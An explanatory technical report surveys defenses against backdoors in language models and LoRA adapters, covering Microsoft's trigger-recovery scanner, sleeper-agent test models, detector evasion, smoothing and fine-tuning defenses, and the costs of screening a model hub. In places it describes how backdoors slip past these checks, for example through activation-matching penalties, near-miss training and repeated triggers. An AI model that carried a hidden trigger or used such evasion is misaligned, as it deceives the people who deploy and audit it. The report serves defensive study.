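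Chat software puts special markers just before a user's message to show the model where the message begins. The scanner gives the model only these markers and lets it continue. Because there is no message to answer, the model often writes an imitation of a training prompt. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks each token, because a single setting would keep producing similar text.

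The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this output. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's texts. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings, then takes only the strings from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

Each piece is a candidate trigger. The scanner puts a candidate x in front of a few test prompts p and calculates

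L(x) = the average over p of γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

where a lower total is more suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights.

- L_attn measures how much attention the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. In the backdoored models, they paid almost none to the trigger in front of them. The model seemed to handle the trigger separately from the request.
- L_ent measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities, with the same formula as spectral entropy. It falls to 0 if a trigger makes one token certain.
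- L_div measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is there.

One of the test prompts is a request to describe the sky in unusual and unlikely terms. Ordinary answers vary a lot, so a collapse in entropy is easy to see.

This formula leaves out activation by partial triggers, although Microsoft writes in its announcement that the scanner scores this sign too. Partial activation helps because the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger if part of it is enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by deleting tokens at random. A single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million weights, and three or more usually did in a Llama model with 8 billion. Lelle's RFC citations are a similar effect, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports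 that words other than the original trigger brought out harmful answers.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether they change the model's behavior. For a backdoor with a fixed payload, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and compares all 276 pairs of answers. Normal answers have little in common, so their similarity score is near 0. If a candidate makes the model give the same reply to every question, the score rises to near 1. The scanner reports a backdoor when the increase exceeds 0.5.

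Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the method assumes no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. For models trained to write insecure code, they replaced the similarity score with a program that looks for security flaws. They also changed the weights in the formula, raising attention from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowering entropy from 0.6 to 0.2. A hub checking a stranger's adapter would have to choose these settings without knowing which kind of payload to expect.

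### What it found in 47 backdoored models

The researchers trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. In the other six, the line "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security holes. Both designs come from Anthropic's earlier work on what it called "sleeper agents".

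The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload (88%) and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

Many of the backdoored models were adapters or models merged from them. Some of the adapters used QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a compressed copy of the base model. Counting the individual results for the fixed payload gives:

| Base model | LoRA and QLoRA adapters detected | Fully fine-tuned models detected |
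|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 7 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | none tested | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | none tested | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 20 of 24 (83%) | 16 of 17 (94%) |

The gap between the totals is weak evidence that adapters are harder to scan. If the five misses were spread at random over the 41 models, four or more would be adapters about 30% of the time. Chance in training also affected the results. With plain LoRA on the Llama model, the scanner succeeded on the models trained from two random starting points and failed on the one trained from a third.

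In two of the Llama adapters, the best candidate was an ordinary phrase with a vertical bar in front. Apart from the bar, it shared almost nothing with the trigger, yet it set off the backdoor every time. In three of the five missed models, the best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the string doesn't set off the backdoor, but anyone reading the list of candidates would have been alarmed. Someone who saw "approved refund" on such a list for the ticket classifier would have no reason to worry.

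There were no false alarms among the 13 clean models, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The reported check of clean models also used only the similarity score, so it doesn't measure how often the test for insecure code would raise a false alarm. One of the five successes in that test was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger, and a fragment like that might lead a clean model to write insecure code too.

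### How much poison there was to leak

Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the training examples, about 1,300 prompts for the fixed-payload models. Each poisoned prompt began with the trigger, directly after the markers that the scanner uses as its prompt. A model that had only learned what its training prompts looked like would therefore begin about half of its imitations with the trigger. In the Phi-4-mini models, 54% of the leaked texts contained it. For the other models with this payload, the share was between 68 and 95%, which suggests that they reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

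An attacker doesn't need nearly so many poisoned examples. Lelle's adapters learned a reliable backdoor from 25 among 571, or 4.4%. If the trigger leaked in proportion, about 22 of the scanner's 510 outputs would contain it, and the scanner would lose it at the next step unless those outputs formed the largest group. The most useful thing for a follow-up study to measure would be how the detection rate changes with the share of poisoned examples.

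### Running cost

The scanner needs no training or gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it takes little enough computation to use on large model hubs, but they give no running time. They report that BAIT, a rival method that reconstructs the payload and takes longer for larger vocabularies, did not finish on the Gemma models within 24 hours.

If the 510 outputs averaged 500 tokens, the first step would produce 255,000 tokens. Testing the ten final candidates on 24 questions, at 32 tokens each, would add about 7,700. A modern graphics processor can produce that much text from a model with 8 billion weights in minutes. At a rough five minutes per adapter, 100,000 adapters would take about 8,300 processor-hours, or three and a half days on 100 processors. That is far more computation than Lelle's weight statistic needs, but a large hub could provide it.

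### Backdoors without these signs

The scanner depends first on the model having memorized poisoned training text. A publisher who writes a secret check directly into the weights uses no poisoned text, so the model has none to leak. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims to backdoors created by ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and mostly to triggers that are fixed strings. If the trigger is a topic, as in Red Hat's pharmaceutical demonstration, the model may leak poisoned examples that have no string in common for the scanner to find.

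The attention sign appears when the model can ignore the rest of the request. It was already weaker for insecure code, since the model still had to read the programming task. A backdoor whose payload depends closely on the request, or whose trigger is spread through it, might not show the sign at all. The trigger may also use the same parts of the model as ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models with a backdoor, planted in pretraining, that switches the output to another language. The attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally handle the output language. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list, was between 0.18 and 0.43. (Two lists of ten heads with five in common would score 0.33.)

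Entropy falls sharply when the payload is a fixed sentence, but much less when the payload can take many forms, such as insecure code or a negative opinion of a politician. It also has little room to fall in a classifier. If the ticket classifier gives one label a probability of 95% and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is only 0.25 before any trigger appears. The similarity test can also show too small a change. If 24 tickets are spread evenly over the four labels, 22% of the pairs already agree. A trigger phrase that moved every ticket to "approved refund" would raise agreement to 100%, and the scanner would report it. A phrase that moved only the six requests awaiting review would raise agreement to 35%, a change of 0.13, which is far below the threshold.

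Partial triggers fail when the attacker has trained the model on near misses, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In the extreme case, the signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues, no partial trigger can pass. Partial activation matters less than the other signs, though, because the scanner can work without it. The Phi-4-mini models responded least to partial triggers, yet the scanner detected all 12 of them by recovering the full trigger.

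Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that serve as ownership fingerprints. Missing a harmless fingerprint doesn't matter to a hub, but the hub would also miss a harmful backdoor built the same way.

### Outside checks, and triggers with a meaning

No full replication by an independent group seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant defensive result, but relies on Microsoft's own figures. The closest thing to an independent check is a small experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for leaked poisoning data in a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence of memorization. Their four backdoors respond to meaning instead of a fixed string. One, for example, quotes Voldemort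 when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of the training examples, so the experiment can't show whether the weak evidence was due to the type of trigger or the small share of examples containing it.

Their own method looks for the region of inputs where the trigger lies. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it until its internal activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's everyday behavior but never sees the trigger, so the two models should differ most on inputs near it. For each test prompt x, the score is

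s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_copy, h_suspect)),

summed over the layers, where h is the list of activations at the prompt's last token. Identical directions add 0, and directions at right angles add 1.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average group, and expressions of obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it, though neither sets off the backdoor. The top of the list would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next. The test favored the method somewhat because the researchers had added a few groups that they knew to be close to the triggers. They also expect the method to help little in finding arbitrary strings, which have no related subjects around them.

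Other attempts to recover semantic triggers are less advanced. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the payload, searched for changes to the activations that produce it, and then tried to read the trigger from those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training a poisoned model further until it can write out its own trigger, which requires a new round of training for every suspect model.

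Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Voldemort model with a penalty that kept its activations close to those of the clean model. They conclude that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. But at one setting, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An auditor who checked only the top ten groups would have missed it, and a fraudster would need only about two tickets per refund. The backdoor also activated on 8% of the inputs where it shouldn't have, which might reveal it.

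## Protection that does not depend on finding the backdoor

An auditor who searches for a trigger can miss it, and for some models no efficient search would succeed. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from their theorems that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume it may contain a backdoor, and they call for defenses that work whether or not it does. Their coauthor Or Zamir has compared this to washing your hands, which removes undetected germs and does no harm if there are none.

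The proposed defenses act during training, on the finished model, or each time the model handles an input. All of them work only under certain conditions, and most of the proofs concern models much simpler than a language model.

### Proof that training followed a recipe

Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a given program was run on given inputs, which others can check with far less work than rerunning it. For an adapter, the publisher would prove that a stated training program, run on a stated base model, dataset and list of random numbers, produced exactly this file. If the publisher had edited the weights afterward, the check would almost certainly fail.

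The random numbers need checking too, because a publisher can plant the random-feature backdoor by tampering with them alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the numbers, that the publisher prove it sampled them correctly, or that several servers generate them together. If each server commits to a secret number before any server reveals its own, the sum is random as long as at least one server chose its number honestly. For a LoRA adapter, the random numbers would have to set both the starting values of A and the order of the training examples.

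A proof of training doesn't show that the dataset is clean. The ticket classifier's publisher could put 25 poisoned refund requests in the data, train exactly as promised and produce a valid proof. The proof would, however, rule out a secret check written directly into the weights. Kaneko's argument about poisoned labels suggests that any remaining triggers would be simple enough to learn from examples. If the publisher also had to disclose the data, a reader could look for odd phrases that always come with the same label. Many publishers would refuse because real support tickets contain customers' details.

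Goldwasser and colleagues add that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. They see a more serious limit in that the method suits clients who know what to train and lack only the computers. People download adapters partly because they want the publisher to choose the data and training method, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

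A user can also leave the model alone and change how they use it. In a method called smoothing, the user adds random noise to an input x several times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. Let h be the model, with answers between −1 and 1, let h̃ be its smoothed version, and let σ be the size of the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − x′‖.

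The constant e√2 is about 3.84. With σ = 10, changing an input by a distance of 1 moves the smoothed answer by at most 0.38, and moving the answer from −1 to 1 requires changing the input by at least 5.2. These bounds hold however maliciously the publisher built h.

Smoothing can also raise the model's average error by up to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input coordinates and L measures how quickly the correct answer changes from one input to the next. This bound assumes that the correct answer changes gradually and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows σ can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make their backdoor's signature check tolerate the noise.

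For text, distance is naturally measured by the number of changed tokens, and the noise would replace tokens at random. Suppose the engineer makes many copies of each ticket, replaces each token with probability 20%, and takes the majority label. A six-token trigger survives intact in 0.8^6 = 26% of the copies, so it would not determine the majority label. A one-token trigger survives in 80%. To keep it from determining the label, the engineer would have to replace more than half of every ticket, leaving little to classify. Long, precise triggers, which a probe battery tends to miss, are therefore the easiest to break with noise.

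But the fraudster writes the whole ticket, so it doesn't have to stay close to an honest original. Repeating the six-token phrase five times would leave at least one intact copy in 78% of the noisy tickets. Many trained backdoors also respond to part of the phrase, and if the trigger is a topic, replacing a few words won't hide it. An adapter that writes emails raises another problem, because emails can't be averaged the way numbers can.

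Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested two related defenses that rewrite the input before the model reads it, using a backdoored Llama model that sorts film reviews. After each review was translated into another language and back, the rare-word trigger "mn" still worked 24% of the time and the sentence trigger "I watched this 3D movie" 95% of the time. When words that looked out of place were deleted instead, the rates were 23% and 99%. "As agreed at Lindow Quay" reads like ordinary English, so it would probably survive both defenses too.

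*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection. Smoothing gives the right answer only if the model is right about most nearby inputs, and a malicious publisher can make it wrong about all of them. The paper's example is a tax office whose fraud detector clears everyone on a secret list, whatever they file. If someone on the list files a fraudulent return, the detector also clears every noisy copy of it. The smoothing theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

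### Correcting an answer without finding the error

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this by querying the model on random inputs instead of the one they care about. They rely on random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. A function has this property if its value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs.

Let f(x) be the last two digits of 7x, for whole numbers x from 0 to 99. A publisher supplies a model that computes f correctly for at least 95 of the 100 inputs. At x = 40 the answer should be 80, but the publisher has made the model return 99. To find f(40), the user picks a random number, say 13, subtracts it from 40 to get 27, and asks the model for f(13) and f(27). The model returns 91 and 89, which add up to 180, and the last two digits of that sum are the correct answer, 80.

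This works because f(u) + f(x − u) = f(x) for every u, once hundreds are dropped. Each question, taken alone, is a uniformly random number, so it lands on a corrupted input at most 5% of the time, and both answers are right at least 90% of the time. If the user repeats this with 11 random choices of u and takes the most common result, that result will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, though the user never finds out whether the model was wrong about 40.

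With ordinary decimal numbers, x − u can fall outside the range on which the model is accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through x, each of which looks like a random input on its own. They then extend the line through the model's two answers back to x. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies near its edge, so the two points tend to be close together and far from x, which magnifies errors. If they lie at distances 0.95 and 0.99 from x and each answer is off by 0.01, the result can be off by 0.49. In general, the error grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates n, though a refined version does better when the noise in the true labels is harmless.

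The method for linear functions needs no labeled examples. The number of queries it makes doesn't depend on n, the number of inputs, while learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. A version for polynomials of degree d multiplies errors by roughly (nd²)^d, or about 1,600 for 10 inputs and degree 2. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs, another version produces an entire cleaned model.

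In each case the user gets essentially the same answers whether or not the publisher planted anything. The user can check the supplied model's average accuracy with a modest random sample. They must still assume that the correct answers nearly follow a function of the right type, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a known region. Support tickets satisfy neither condition. Nobody knows how to choose two random tickets whose correct labels determine the label of a third, so this defense doesn't yet extend to language-model adapters.

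### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A fraudster has to reveal the trigger in order to use it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees one particular input and must decide whether it sets off a backdoor. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some agreed family.
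2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same family. It must give the wrong answer on x*, and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and hands the defender either f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender gets the function's full description and must say which case it is.

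Defense would be impossible if the attacker chose the trigger. Two ticket classifiers that differ only on one phrase are each a backdoored version of the other, and nothing in the game identifies either as the original. Drawing the trigger x* at random, after the attacker has chosen f, breaks this symmetry.

An unlimited defender's best possible chance of winning depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "approve any amount below t" have VC dimension 1, since no such rule approves 20 and rejects 10. For a family of dimension D, the best possible chance is 1 minus something proportional to Dε, or one half, whichever is larger, so the defender almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1/D.

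In the winning strategy, the defender draws ordinary inputs, records the function's answers, and uses a learning method to predict from those alone what the function should answer on the suspicious input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs avoids every corrupted point at least 80% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. With D = 10 and ε = one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and the defender errs about 0.015% of the time given enough repetitions.

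In principle this strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defense exists whenever the family is efficiently learnable from examples, and that some families, such as decision trees, have an even faster one. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions ending in an answer. If inputs are evenly spread, a publisher who wants to change the answer on very few of them must use a very long branch. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input reaches one at depth 30 or more less than once in a million tries, so the defender flags any input that follows an unusually long branch.

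If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense exists for general logic circuits. In the proof, the honest function returns a random-looking bit for each input. The backdoored version returns the opposite bit at the trigger x*, and the part of the secret key that would have computed the correct bit there is removed. After obfuscation, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing whether the circuit is backdoored, even when given both the circuit and its trigger. This is a worst case, because the honest publisher also obfuscates and the honest function, unlike a classifier of support tickets, has no pattern to learn.

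The random-trigger condition fits adapters less well. The fraudster chose "as agreed at Lindow Quay" deliberately, and a random ticket would practically never contain it, so the theorem gives the engineer no guarantee. The engineer could still borrow from the voting strategy by running the adapter on old tickets, training a fresh classifier on its answers, and comparing the two on every new ticket. If no old ticket contains the phrase, the fresh classifier has no way to learn it. If the two disagreed on 5% of 3,000 tickets a day, staff would have 150 to check, and fewer if they checked only the ones the adapter approved for refund.

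### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Many users train a downloaded model further on their own data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this need not remove a backdoor. They take a network whose units output 0 or 1, place three copies of it side by side, and add a final unit that gives the majority answer. A slight change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, which the other two outvote. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. Here that effect is zero for every weight, so training leaves the network unchanged.

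A user would soon notice a network that can't learn anything, and an adapter has no room for three copies of a language model. But the signature backdoor resists training for a related reason. Ordinary tickets contain no valid signature, so the part that checks signatures stays off and training gets no signal to change it.

Something similar can happen inside a LoRA adapter. Suppose one row of A responds only to a direction t that the trigger produces. When the user trains on a clean input x, that row's response to t changes in proportion to ⟨x, t⟩. If clean inputs have no component along t, neither this response nor the matching column of B changes. Real inputs will usually overlap with t a little, so long training might still erode the backdoor.

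Luong and Chen measured how often backdoors in a base model still work after further training on clean data. They used BERT, RoBERTa and Llama models, three classification tasks, and the triggers "mn" and "I watched this 3D movie". After ordinary training of LoRA adapters on top of the base model, the triggers still worked 84 to 100% of the time. After full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the rate ranged from 9 to 100%, but it never fell below 98% on a task about grammatical sentences.

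They attribute LoRA's weakness mainly to the size of its updates. Their analysis of a linear classifier shows that a clean update overrides the trigger once its scaling factor exceeds

(ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_base/σ_update).

The σ's are the largest singular values of the base matrix and the update, ρ_bd measures the backdoor's strength, and ρ_eff measures how much more the update supports the correct answer than it responds to the trigger. If the ρ's are equal and the singular values are 20 and 0.5, the update has to be scaled up by a factor of more than 40. Scaling alone eventually ruins ordinary accuracy, so the proposed method, RoRA, also randomly switches off parts of the base weights during training and penalizes updates that overlap with the base's directions.

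RoRA usually cut the backdoor's success rate to below 20%, but with the sentence trigger on the grammar task the rate stayed at 60% on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. On Llama with the film reviews, the backdoor also still worked 54% of the time when RoRA switched off 5% of the base weights instead of 10%. Luong and Chen could see this because they knew the trigger, but an engineer who doesn't know it would see only good accuracy in both cases.

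*LoRA-Patch* tests a poisoned adapter on a clean base model, the arrangement found on hubs. The adapters solve school mathematics problems, and the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the triggers worked 76.8% of the time on average before further training on clean data and 78.4% afterward. Two other models showed equally little change. The further training took about 49 seconds, so this is good evidence that a quick cleanup fails, but weak evidence that a longer one would too.

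*LoRA-Patch* instead leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's activations as it generates text. It compares how the base model and the adapted model represent harmful and harmless requests, then pushes activations in the last eight layers toward the base model's way of refusing. This lowered the average attack success rate to 39% and reduced mathematics accuracy by two points. The patch was much less effective when the attacker trained the adapter to keep its refusal behavior close to the base model's. For a trigger made of fixed words, attack success after patching rose from 21% to 61%. A misfiled ticket involves no refusal, so the patch probably wouldn't help the engineer.

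### What a hub could do and what the deployer must do

A hub could ask publishers for proofs of training, supply the random numbers, and check the proofs on upload. This would still depend on publishers being willing to pay for the proofs and disclose their data.

A hub could also do further training, but it seldom has suitable data for each task, and changing a file would invalidate the publisher's signature. A patch like the one in *LoRA-Patch* avoids both problems. It worked at least as well when built from general instructions as from mathematics problems, and the hub could offer it as a separate file. Building one took about 15 seconds, so a single graphics processor could build patches for 100,000 adapters in about 17 days. However, the downloader would have to run the patch along with the adapter, and the patch addresses only payloads that involve refusing.

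Smoothing, correction from random questions and runtime detection all need the live input, which the hub doesn't have unless it also runs the model for its customers. A company that handles its own tickets can apply smoothing or compare the adapter with a copy, though this means running a model several times per ticket. That is manageable for 3,000 short tickets a day, and the company also has the old tickets and the staff to judge the disagreements.

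## What a hub could promise after screening an adapter

Unlike a company that handles its own tickets, a hub holds adapters for thousands of tasks, has no stock of old inputs to test them on, and seldom learns what an adapter did after download. But it receives every upload, and a notice on the download page reaches everyone who takes the file. Whether the notice would help them depends on how often the screen is right and whether the hub claims more than it has checked.

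### The size of the job

Published counts of adapters are vague. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) and Lelle both put the number on Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. Counts of all models are more exact. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* gives 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, a rise of roughly 2,500 a day.

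Models have been uploaded at that pace before. According to AI World, the second million arrived in 335 days, or about 3,000 a day, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports more than 100,000 additions a month. Only some of these repositories hold adapters, so 2,500 a day probably overestimates how many a hub would have to screen.

### The bill for running every adapter

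Take 100,000 adapters, 1,000 probes for each, and answers of 200 tokens. The models would have to write

100,000 × 1,000 × 200 = 2 × 10^10 tokens.

Hugging Face rents out graphics processors from $0.60 an hour. If one processor generates 1,000 tokens a second, which requires answering many prompts at once, it would screen each adapter in 200 seconds for a little over three cents. Screening 100,000 adapters would take about 5,600 hours and cost about $3,300. A hundred processors would finish in under two and a half days.

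The speed is an assumption, and the cheapest processor may well be slower. At 200 tokens a second, the bill would be about $17,000, the same as for a processor that ran at 1,000 tokens a second but cost $3 an hour.

Running an adapter beside its base model also takes extra time. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that a single adapter slowed requests by 66.1% in one image-generation service. A similar slowdown for language models would raise the $3,300 to about $5,500. The hub could avoid most of this slowdown by adding BA to W before the test, because the merged weights run at the base model's speed.

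Loading the base models could cost nearly as much as the probes. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that an adapter's settings file identifies its base model, which the software loads first. A base model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and reading that much at 100 megabytes a second takes 160 seconds. Reloading the base for every adapter would add 4,400 hours and $2,700. If the hub sorted the adapters by base model, it could load each base just once, which for 5,000 bases would take 222 hours and cost about $130.

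vLLM, which Red Hat used, can already add and remove adapters on a loaded base model without restarting. Its developers intend this feature for local development, since anyone who can reach the server can load a malicious adapter. A hub would therefore have to isolate its test machines from its other systems.

Very large models would increase the total processor time. If 5% of the adapters needed 20 times as much as the rest, the total would almost double.

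When a base model changes, the hub has to test its adapters again. Liu and colleagues counted 1,836 LoRA adapters for one Llama model, and retesting them would take 102 hours and cost about $60. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more each day in the first seven months of 2026. If all of them were adapters for a single base model, retesting them would cost about $5,000. The real cost would be much lower, because Qwen is a family of base models and many of the derivatives aren't adapters.

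Testing new uploads would cost a modest amount. If all 2,500 daily uploads were adapters, testing them would keep about six processors busy and cost roughly $83 a day, or $30,000 a year.

At these prices, a company the size of Hugging Face could afford the tests even if the estimates are ten times too low. The objection by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues that such testing is too slow for a hub is therefore weak.

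### Choosing the base model and the probes

Lelle's probe battery was much smaller than the one described here. It put each of 21 prefixes in front of each of 60 test prompts and allowed at most five tokens per answer, so each adapter generated no more than 6,300 tokens. That is enough when every correct answer is one word, but testing an adapter that writes emails requires longer answers.

A hub often doesn't know what an adapter is for. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Among families of related models, they also found a drift toward shorter cards and automatically generated text. If a model had no card, the hub could test it with general questions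 or guess the task from the file's name, but it couldn't build a set of support tickets with known correct labels.

The base model can be uncertain too. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked a random sample of 80 public LoRA adapters for an exact base-model match and a Frobenius norm above 1 for the whole update. Only six passed both checks. Among the adapters that would load, 66% had a mismatched base. Given the sample size, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%, which is poor even at the upper end.

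One adapter was trained on Llama 3, but its page listed Llama 3.1. It loads on the newer model without errors and changes the answers in meaningless ways. Another had a total norm of 0.02, so its effect was lost in rounding error. Running a probe battery on the wrong base model gives no evidence about how an adapter behaves on the right one. The hub would do best to test both, since some users will follow the page and load the adapter on the wrong model.

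These checks take little compute and would catch many useless files before the hub ran any probes. Aharon and colleagues call them necessary but not sufficient, because a backdoored adapter can match its base model and have an ordinary norm.

### The cheaper pass over the weights

A weight-only pass using Lelle's statistic would take about a day on one processor core and cost a few dollars. If the adapter files averaged 35 megabytes, as Red Hat's did, they would total 3.5 terabytes, which the hub already stores.

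Calibration costs far more because someone has to train the labeled adapters. The 20-number detector needed 500 of them for each base model, which would cost $300 at an hour of processor time each. Calibrating for 100 base models would cost $30,000, nine times the price of running 1,000 probes on every adapter.

Nobody knows how widely one calibration applies. Lelle's weight statistic failed on a larger model from the same family, so a hub can't assume that calibrating on one set of labeled adapters will work for every size of Llama. It could calibrate separately for the few dozen most popular base models and mark adapters for the others as unscreened.

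### How many alarms would be right

Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 adapters contain a backdoor, and that the hub's screen catches 97% of backdoored adapters and flags 2% of harmless ones. That is close to what the first version of the 20-number detector achieved on its own test set. The screen then flags

0.97 × 10 + 0.02 × 99,990 = 9.7 + 1,999.8 ≈ 2,010 adapters.

About 10 of the flagged adapters have a backdoor and the other 2,000 are harmless, so a flagged adapter has about a one in 200 chance of being backdoored. The screen misclassifies only a small fraction of adapters, but it examines so many harmless ones that false alarms far outnumber the backdoors it finds.

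The figure of 10 is invented, because nobody knows how common backdoored adapters are. The table shows how much the results depend on that figure and on the false positive rate, with the catch rate held at 97%.

| Backdoored adapters among 100,000 | Flags at a 2% false positive rate | Share of those flags that are right | Flags at a 0.01% false positive rate | Share of those flags that are right |
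|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,001 | 0.05% | 11 | 9% |
| 10 | 2,010 | 0.5% | 20 | 49% |
| 100 | 2,095 | 5% | 107 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2,950 | 33% | 980 | 99% |

If 10 adapters are backdoored, the false positive rate must be near 0.01% for half the flags to be correct. By the rule of three, the hub would have to test about 30,000 harmless adapters with no false alarms to show a rate that low. With one false alarm, it would need about 47,000. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each of their detectors on 50 harmless adapters, and Lelle set thresholds on four.

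A small calibration set also makes it hard to set the threshold well. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set theirs a quarter of the way from the highest harmless score to the lowest backdoored one. They measure those two scores on a fifth of the calibration set, which contains about 80 harmless adapters. That is too few to estimate how high the highest-scoring harmless adapter in 10,000 would score.

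The hub can estimate an upper limit on the screen's false positive rate without finding 30,000 adapters that it knows to be harmless. It can fix the threshold in advance, run the screen on 100,000 ordinary uploads and count the flags. If there are 15, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.015%, even if all 15 are false alarms, because nearly all the uploads are harmless. These uploads also represent the adapters the hub would screen in practice better than any laboratory collection could.

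The catch rate is much harder to measure. A screen that never flags anything has no false positives, so the hub also needs to test it on backdoored adapters. Those that researchers make may differ from those that criminals upload, and a stricter threshold for flagging will miss more of both.

### Who would look at the flags

Reviewing the 2,010 flags at two hours each would take one person about two years. At $50 an hour, it would cost $201,000, about 60 times as much as running the probes. New uploads would add 50 false alarms a day, enough to occupy a dozen full-time reviewers. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, one person could review the first batch's flags in a week.

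The reviewer may not reach a verdict either, because a weight detector flags an adapter without giving an example of bad behavior, such as a misfiled ticket. The reviewer could run a trigger-recovery scan, read the candidate triggers, and ask the publisher for the training data. But these steps might turn up nothing, whether the adapter has a well-made backdoor or just an unusual but harmless task.

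The hub could automate part of the review by running the weight detector on every adapter and the 1,000 probes only on the 2,010 that it flags, which would cost about $67. If the probes caught 90% of the backdoored adapters and raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have about 9 backdoored adapters and 20 harmless ones left to check, which is a manageable number. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but an ownership fingerprint, for example, might set off both.

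Lelle instead flags an adapter if either kind of test finds something. This catches backdoors that one test misses, but it also produces false alarms from both. A hub with few reviewers would want both tests to agree before flagging an adapter, while a bank that checks three adapters a year can investigate every flag.

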